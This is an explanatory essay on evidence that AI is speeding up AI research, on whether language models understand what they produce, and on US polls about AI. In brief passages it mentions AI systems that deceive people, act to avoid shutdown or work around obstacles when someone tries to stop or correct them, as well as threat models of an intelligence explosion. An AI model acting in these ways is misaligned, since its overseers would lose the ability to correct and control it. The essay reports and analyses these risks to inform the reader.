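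One of the main disagreements among forecasters is whether faster thinking can indirectly shorten waiting times for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays the same, the pace of new discoveries grows with the square root of labour, so ten times as much labour makes discoveries about 3.2 times faster, and adding more labour can raise the pace without limit. Under Amdahl's law, if half the time is spent on labour and half on waiting, the same tenfold change gives a speed-up of 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

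The models differ because Cotra's allows labour to substitute for experiments. A researcher with ten days to think about each experiment might find a small one that settles the question, or notice that an old result already settles it. Amdahl's law assumes that all the original experiments are still necessary. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and substitution gets harder as researchers run out of experiments they can avoid.

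Cotra's model also implies that a company whose rate of AI progress has doubled must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress depends partly on buying more chips for training, which AI has not accelerated, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to make up the difference. In the square-root model, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers must be sped up roughly tenfold.

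### What the laboratories report

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that OpenAI's models were writing or co-writing about 80% of that company's code. These figures are strong evidence that AI models help write the companies' code.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

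Anthropic has also run tests closer to research. In one, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. However, people set the goal and the test, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

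In a more open-ended project, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

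Choosing what to do next is the skill AI would need most to automate AI research, and test results for it depend heavily on which cases are picked. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude that knew how each session ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An AI that catches researchers' mistakes is useful, but these results are not evidence that it could direct the research itself.

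AI can also take over parts of the research without speeding up the whole process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved, but that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

On November 29 the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the term covered AI systems helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix errors in their successors. Kavukcuoglu did not say the process ran by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing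 it.

The two statements may describe the same facts. In the broad sense of the term, AI could have played a major part in building the Gemini 4 models without changing the overall rate of progress, for example if its help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Google also released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Still, "a major factor" in growing capabilities is hard to reconcile with "no significant acceleration". Google may have changed its view, or it may have described its work more enthusiastically to a newspaper than in a safety report.

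The best public evidence of feedback comes from outside evaluators. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, chips, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

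Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models in the index, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

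A faster rate could also come from more chips or more staff. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and said that other causes probably contributed to the early part, in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered. The finding deserves more weight than a company's praise of its own tools, but less than a result that outsiders could reproduce.

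Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used it to estimate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%.

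### When a loop runs away

A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 is evidence of feedback. Whether growth runs away depends on how each round's gain compares with the gain before it, which a simple sum can show. Suppose the first round of AI research adds 10 points to some measure of capability, and each later gain is half the one before:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

The loop is real, since every round contributes to the next, but the total never passes 20 points. Now suppose each gain is 1.2 times the one before:

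10 + 12 + 14.4 + 17.28 + …

This adds up to about 260 points after ten rounds and nearly 1,870 after twenty, and the total grows without limit. If every gain is exactly 10 points, the total also grows without limit, but at a constant rate.

The ratio between one gain and the next therefore matters more than the size of the first gain. This ratio could start above 1, while AI agents take over tasks that people used to do slowly, and drop below 1 once chips become the bottleneck. Even when the total gain has a limit, that limit can be high. With a ratio of 0.95, the total approaches 200 points, twenty times the first gain, which might be more change than any government could handle.

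The length of the rounds matters too. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and even equal gains from each round would add up to infinity by the end of the second year. Some economists use "singularity" in this literal sense when they write about economic growth. Training runs and experiments take time, so no real laboratory could keep shortening its rounds this way forever, but it might do so at first.

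METR's estimate compares only two periods, so it isn't enough to determine the ratio. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. A company could double its speed once and then continue at the new speed indefinitely, which would be important but not an explosion.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence that the speed-up could continue, because an imminent bottleneck might already have shown up in the data. But research can run into a limit that was not visible a few months earlier, as Anthropic did when code review became too slow.

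Lifland and colleagues conclude that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of their methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. When they filtered their main model for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, its median date was February 2027. The date moved later when they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Several of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's account of its own work, so they don't independently confirm each other. Cotra likewise says that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", which depends on the ratio.

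Some leading AI scientists had already warned in September 2026 that this could happen. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes their paper, whose authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, an Anthropic co-founder and Geoffrey Hinton. In one scenario, a year of advances takes a few weeks. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They call for independent evaluators, mandatory incident reporting, more government insight into automated AI research, and ways to pause it.

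The paper also lists what could prevent an explosion: shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns, and the time training runs take. Each could push the ratio below 1 or stop the rounds from getting shorter. Olson's article first cites the paper as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion and mentions further down that the authors consider one far from certain, so a reader who stopped halfway would have mistaken a conditional warning for a prediction.

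The paper's case for acting early does not depend on an intelligence explosion being likely. If a year of progress might happen in weeks, governments would have no time to set up inspections once the explosion had begun. That is a reason to build the means to slow research before they are needed, much as cities build flood barriers without expecting a flood every year.

### Does human involvement rule out a loop?

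Some sceptics reject the idea of recursive self-improvement because people still run AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers pointed to the large gap between coding agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that would manage the entire effort. The article calls the potential for recursive self-improvement "distant". The observation is correct and is a good argument against claims of automation, but not against claims of feedback. People ran nearly everything at Anthropic during the period in which METR found that progress had doubled.

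Amdahl's law applies here too. If people must do 10% of the original work, and AI does the rest almost instantly, research becomes up to ten times faster. If people must do 5%, the limit is twenty times. So a need for human judgement limits the speed-up, but that limit can be very high. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it says its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose good research questions. The argument assumes that choosing questions takes only a small part of researchers' time, and that chips don't become the bottleneck first.

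The share of work that needs people can also shrink. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed code changes, and found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Human involvement is a poor measure of safety as well as of speed, because someone who approves changes without time to read them still counts as "involved".

Not all the sceptics in *RSI Is the New AGI* make this mistake. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that works on automating labour, pointed to bottlenecks in data and computing power. His objection is about whether gains can keep growing, and it would hold even in a fully automated laboratory. Arun Rao, who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, said only that reaching recursive self-improvement would take longer than Anthropic expects. METR's report does not refute either objection.

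Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

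METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. A company can reach that threshold while people still choose every project and approve every release.

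## Imitation and understanding

Two opposite beliefs about language models, each with some basis in fact, affect how people judge claims of self-improvement. One is that a model only imitates human text, so it can't improve on what people already know. If that were true, automated AI research would soon run out of ideas. The other is that a model that performs like an expert must understand its work and want things as a person does. To people who believe this, every capable system seems to have its own plans.

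### What a model imitates

Pretraining is imitation in a precise sense, because the model's error is measured against what people wrote, whether or not they were right. If 70% of the answers to some question in the training text are wrong, the error is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%. A perfect imitator would therefore repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them.

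Later training can change this through reinforcement learning on checked results, which makes only the correct answers more likely, so the 30% can climb towards 100% whatever most people wrote. Search can help even if the weights stay the same. If a model solves a problem in only 1% of independent attempts, software that makes 500 attempts and checks them all has a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, of finding a solution. Both methods need a reliable way to check answers, which is why they work best in mathematics, programming and games.

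Lin gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol was one that a professional would almost never have played, but it was strong, and professionals later adopted it. Tools can also make a large difference. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. These models do produce text by predicting the next token, but that doesn't limit what a system built around one can find out.

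### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. AI has since solved harder problems, but this one is an especially good test of whether AI only copies, because nine mathematicians traced where the ideas in the disproof came from. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a weaker test. Scientific American reports an allegation, which OpenAI denies, that the company began working on the proof after learning that two other researchers were using a specific method on a related problem.

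Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more. On the original grid, a point 1 step across and 8 steps up is √65 away, and so is a point 4 across and 7 up, since 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Counting every direction, a point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 therefore gives about 8n pairs.

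Larger grids contain distances with even more such combinations, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder puts this gain at about 1% more pairs for each doubling of the points (2^0.014 ≈ 1.01). Under Erdős's conjecture, even a gain this small could not continue as n grows.

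The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to pick one more complicated number system and let the set of points grow. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's result again, so there is no reason to expect the choice of system to matter. The model instead kept the limit on the size of the points fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. The points of such a system form a regular pattern in a space with many dimensions, and projecting part of that pattern onto a plane gives the new arrangement.

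The model could not have copied this proof, because no such proof existed. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) say in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so a model that repeated the usual opinion would have given the wrong answer. The main ingredients were already in the number theory literature, but nobody had combined them for this purpose. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, had tried to build a counterexample from number systems. He considered using increasingly complicated ones but found the idea "very scary", since such attempts often fail and take a long time to work through.

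In October 2025 the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*, mathematicians then pointed out that the model had reproduced solutions already in the literature. For the later unit distance proof, experts found related work but not the proof itself.

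A sceptic could reply that the model only recombined known ideas and got lucky, a possibility that Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, takes seriously. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits (yes-or-no choices) and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because a searcher without hints could try all 2^k combinations. Ten bits allow 1,024 combinations, and 40 allow more than a trillion. The hint "look for a counterexample" is a single bit, though a surprising one here. Gowers suspects that the whole sequence of hints for this proof is fairly short.

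Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist in the group, thinks the right experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but that they had no reason to. She warns that a published success leaves out all the times AI has offered a wrong proof. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one.

These are good reasons not to infer too much about the depth of the model's thinking. But the claim that imitation can't go beyond what people know is still wrong, because a new combination of old ideas that settles an 80-year-old question adds to human knowledge. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians then strengthened the result substantially within weeks.

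Gowers was relieved that the result was a disproof, because a proof of the conjecture would have needed a major new idea. But in August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included new limits on how densely spheres can be packed, which nobody can establish just by finding a clever example. A stronger case came in November, on multiplying two n × n grids of numbers. The best possible method takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians had sought the value of ω since the late 1960s. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues were extremely confident that ω is 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, which required ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of.

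Sceptics' forecasts have held up poorly. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and mentioned Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis in November. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "shell game" in which people dismiss each achievement and name a new one that would really impress them.

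### Competing views of understanding

A correct proof doesn't show that its author understood it. Some of the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6 came with certificates from Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a proof. Yet the next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Whether the model understood them depends on what understanding is.

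*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known sceptical position, though most of the paper is about the energy and money that large models consume, training data too big for anyone to document, and the prejudices in that data. Bender and her colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also worried that researchers were wasting effort on beating language tests, since some high scores vanished once testers removed accidental clues from the questions.

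"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models do not understand language, for two reasons. First, a language pairs forms (words and sentences) with meanings, but a model's training data contains only forms. Second, people use language to convey intentions to listeners whose minds they try to model, and a language model does neither. The paper concludes that when a model's text seems meaningful, readers have supplied the meaning. It calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together forms from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

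*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish paper on whether models understand, describes a related thought experiment of Bender's in which someone who knows no Thai is locked in a library of Thai books. Given unlimited time, the person might learn to produce plausible replies but would still never understand the language. The paper compares this to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

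The library analogy no longer matches how companies build models. Many models now learn from images as well as text, and reinforcement learning gives them feedback on whether an answer worked, as if someone outside the library tried out each reply and reported back. These changes weaken the claim that training provides only form, but they don't answer the point about intentions, since a model can get feedback on its answers without meaning anything by them.

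The mathematical results don't refute the paper either. Bender and colleagues accept that models can succeed at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Proof is arguably such a task, since Lean checks proofs by form alone. But program code is also a matter of form, so on this reading the parrot argument gives no reason to expect little from AI research. People who use "stochastic parrot" to mean "incapable of anything new" are making a claim about ability that the argument can't support. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but many readers on social media took it as a serious insult to the models.

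On the functional view, understanding something means being able to use information about it appropriately across many tasks. Understanding then comes in degrees, and tests can measure it. A model that can state a theorem, apply it in an unfamiliar setting and find the error in a false proof understands the theorem to that extent. But a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons, as the accidental clues showed, so functional tests have to use varied and unfamiliar problems.

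Others hold that understanding needs a body or conscious experience. On this view, a model can write accurately about pain or the weight of a stone without understanding either, because it has never felt them. This is plausible for words that describe sensations but harder to apply to prime numbers, which can't be sensed. It also implies that even perfect performance would never be enough to show that a model understands.

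Researchers were divided on whether language models could understand language even before ChatGPT existed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed 327 people who had recently published on language technology, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. For models that also had access to images or other data, the figure was 67%. Agreement on text-only models was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. The survey didn't define "understand" and covered possible models rather than existing ones, so its results don't show how many researchers thought the models of 2022 understood language.

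In a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked about intelligence instead. They collected 303 complete responses from researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the respondents, 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. Reasoning was important to 83% of respondents' idea of intelligence, and 59% said that current systems lacked it, while 23% considered a physical body important. Most of these researchers therefore doubted the systems because of abilities they lacked, which later models could gain, rather than because they had no bodies. The survey predates the proofs of 2026, so these percentages may have changed. The philosophical question remains open, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an introduction to the technology, ends by asking whether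 it is right to credit models with "genuine understanding".

### Lin's taxonomy of misconceptions

Lin tries to avoid a choice between parrots and minds by sorting out what people confuse. The taxonomy rests on four distinctions:

- **A. Pretraining and the finished system.** Predicting text is how training begins, but later training and tools affect what the product can do.
- **B. The range of possible outputs and one output.** A model assigns probabilities to many continuations, and the software's settings determine which of them a user sees.
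- **C. Three kinds of memory.** Information can sit in the weights, the context or an external store.
- **D. Competence and agency.** Doing a task well is different from having beliefs, desires and intentions.

Each of the six misconceptions blurs at least one of these distinctions.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Pretraining consists of predicting the next token | Later training and tools also determine what the system can do (A) |
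| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits common patterns in a vast body of text | Bland answers usually come from settings and product choices (B) |
| Models just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most outputs recombine patterns from many sources (C) |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, but products may store information elsewhere | It treats separate kinds of memory as one (C) |
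| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate, removable filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and no core is neutral (A) |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well without a human-like mind | It infers a mind from ability, or dismisses the ability because there is no such mind (D) |

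Lin then looks for these misconceptions in academic publishers' rules on AI, as of April 2026. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) warn that a model's knowledge may stop at the date of its training data. Lin objects that many systems now look up newer information. SAGE and the APS also warn that a model may reproduce long passages of existing text. Lin thinks this draws attention away from a more common problem, the uncredited borrowing of ideas. The American Psychological Association warns that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever authors enter. Lin replies that this depends on the product and its storage rules.

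These readings are somewhat harsh. The policies mostly say what "can", "may" or "will likely" happen, and those statements are true of many products. An editor can write them without being confused about memory or training. Lin's best example is SAGE and APS's statement that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". That is a sweeping claim about minds, and editors can require authors to disclose their use of AI and check their references without making it.

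Lin agrees with those requirements and mainly disputes the reasons given for them. The wording may not have mattered much in practice. Lin cites a study in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, but AI-assisted writing kept rising and was no less common in journals with a policy than in those without.

### Does Lin's own claim hold up?

Lin states flatly that current systems lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, and consciousness, citing mainly an earlier paper by Lin. Yet Lin ends the article by saying that its framework "does not settle" whether models genuinely understand. The two statements are compatible only if a model could genuinely understand without understanding as humans do.

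One argument that models imitate without understanding is that they lack bodies, lasting learning during use and a stable internal state. The lack of a body is decisive only for someone who already thinks that understanding requires one. Lasting learning doesn't seem necessary, since people with severe amnesia can understand a conversation that they will soon forget. Some systems also keep learning, through stored notes or updates to their weights. The lack of a stable internal state is a stronger objection, because a model can take one position in one chat and the opposite in the next. But this counts more against unified beliefs than against understanding, since a person can switch sides in a debate and understand both.

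If "human-like" means "produced in the way humans produce it", Lin is clearly right, since models don't develop through childhood as humans do. If it means that models lack something essential to any real understanding, Lin hasn't shown it. Lin also flatly denies that models are conscious, but the article offers no test for consciousness. Lin's distinction between competence and agency is useful even without these claims.

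### What self-improvement needs

To improve AI, a system has to propose changes, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. These are all skills that people can measure by their results. If models lack some deeper kind of understanding, that lack can slow AI progress only if it makes them worse at research. In that case it will show up as failed experiments and bad choices, and a good measure of research ability will already include it.

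However, a system that performs well on familiar tasks may still lack some kind of understanding, and the gap might show only when it meets a problem unlike anything in its training. The unit distance proof is evidence that models can handle some new problems, but mathematicians could check it within days. Laboratories have no comparable way to check whether a research programme is worth two years of work. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that people choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best AI mathematics so far has come from working through lists of problems that people wrote. In Anthropic's tests, its models caught researchers' mistakes more often than they improved on good decisions, which may reflect the same weakness. That weakness would limit self-improvement whether one called it a lack of understanding or a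 lack of skill.

Self-improvement does not require desire either. AlphaZero got better at chess through training without needing to want to win. Goals still matter for safety, because a system that keeps working towards a result and finds ways around obstacles can do harm whether or not it feels anything. Evaluators therefore need to study what it does when someone tries to stop or correct it. They can learn little about this from how well it performs expert tasks. People who picture a human expert may expect ambition or resentment for which there is no evidence. They may also trust a polite model as they would a kind colleague, although training can leave it with goals that no colleague would have.

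Consciousness matters because people may have duties towards AI systems if those systems can suffer. Beliefs about AI consciousness could also affect the public's fears, but an unconscious system could still design a more capable successor. A rule that applied only to self-aware systems would not cover such a system, which is a reason for caution about the federal amendment that lists self-awareness.

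## What surveys show about public beliefs

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how chatbots work. Mishra (2026) reanalysed their full published dataset in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

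| Answer | Share | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens when a chatbot answers a question?** | | |
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | The scaffold may fetch documents first |
| It guesses the next words from patterns it has learned | 28% | This is how the model produces text |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Some products replace certain answers with fixed messages |
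| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% | People write some of the training examples |
| **How does AI learn to write?** | | |
| It read huge amounts of text | 39% | This describes pretraining |
| Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% | Programmers write the training code |
| People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | Supervised fine-tuning uses worked examples |

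Mishra counts two answers as correct: that the model guesses words and that it reads text. These are the best of the options, although Lin lists next-token prediction as a misconception. The wrong answers are understandable too. For example, someone who had seen ChatGPT search the web before replying had some reason to choose the database.

The four answers to the first question add up to 100%, so people who didn't know aren't counted separately. If everyone had guessed at random, each answer would have received about 25%, so the 28% who chose word prediction may include few people who could explain it. The 45% who chose the database is well above chance, so the idea clearly appeals to people, though some of them had probably never thought about the question before the poll.

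A multiple-choice question also can't measure a belief that isn't among the choices. None of the answers Mishra lists describes a chatbot that retrains itself on every conversation or rewrites its own code. These results therefore don't show how common those two beliefs are, even though those beliefs matter most for the debate about self-improvement.

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 5,119 adults said, in their own words, what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 3% named search engines. These results don't contradict the 45% who chose a database, since naming a technology is different from explaining it. An open question about how chatbots work would be a better check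 on Searchlight's figures.

### Using AI does not seem to teach people how it works

Regular users were no more likely than other people to know what happens when a chatbot answers a question. Only 27% of them said it predicts words, while 44% said it uses a database. They were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that chatbots make things up (49% against 52%). But frequent users, college graduates and younger people were more likely than others to know how AI learns to write.

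Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a similar pattern in a larger survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. In that survey, 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they scored 48% on average. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%. Random guessing would average 50% on true-or-false questions, though a score of 48% would reflect more knowledge if respondents could also answer "not sure".

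Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, said that using AI appears to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. That is plausible, because a chat window shows the answer but not the weights or scaffold that produced it. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it's also possible that confident people are quicker to start using AI. Rutgers weighted its sample to resemble the population, but the respondents were volunteers from online panels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample.

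### What these beliefs could mean for self-improvement

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. The same beliefs could affect how people judge claims that AI improves itself. This is an inference, because Mishra's analysis does not connect people's answers with their views on self-improvement.

Someone who pictures AI as a database might think it improves only when somebody adds entries. A database can't contain a proof that nobody has written, so the unit distance result would seem impossible to them. AI that discovers better ways to build AI would also sound like science fiction, so they would probably underestimate the risk.

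Believing that programmers write every rule an AI follows could lead people to either underestimate or overestimate AI self-improvement. They may conclude that AI can't improve without programmers, and that a company can fix a dangerous habit by deleting the rule behind it. This is too reassuring, because an AI's weights are not written rules. But if they hear that AI "writes its own code," they may imagine a program editing its own rules in seconds, with full control over what it becomes, which exaggerates both the speed and the control.

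People who correctly answer that a chatbot predicts the next word can still wrongly conclude that it could never do research. So Searchlight's respondents might have judged self-improvement no better even if they had all chosen word prediction.

Pollsters could test these guesses by asking the same people how chatbots work, what would have to change for AI to improve itself, and how likely and how harmful they think that would be.

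### Do people think AI has a mind?

Some people imagine a humanlike machine instead of a database, but the surveys give only indirect evidence of how many. When Searchlight asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", 51% knew it means making things up. Another 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. These answers seem to credit the AI with a mind or with stress. However, respondents who had never heard "hallucinate" applied to AI may have relied on the word's ordinary meaning, which describes something that happens to people.

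Other evidence suggests that most people don't confuse AI with a person. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, published it. Respondents chose from a list the things they thought AI can already do. Many said it can't experience genuine emotions, which Bryson Gillette scored as correct, although no accepted test for feelings in AI exists. Fewer than half knew that AI systems can deceive people, and even fewer knew that the systems can act to avoid being shut down.

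That combination could lead people to underestimate risk. For example, someone might reasonably believe that AI has no feelings but wrongly conclude that it therefore has no reason to deceive anyone.

### Worry and regulation in autumn 2026

In September 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted the government to act. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported mid-month that most feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, conducted later that month. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos,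 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters from the end of the month.

| Source | Date of poll | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders | September 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Ortutay and Sanders | September 24–28 | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" important |
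| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| Mousicos | End of September | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |

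None of these questions mentions self-improvement. A person can fear for human survival because of AI-designed weapons, or think AI is moving too fast because of its effect on jobs. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. So most of the demand for regulation would probably remain even if nobody held mistaken beliefs about self-improvement.

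These polls followed public warnings about rogue AI agents and calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies. People who became worried after hearing this were responding to real events and expert opinion, whether or not they could explain how a model works.

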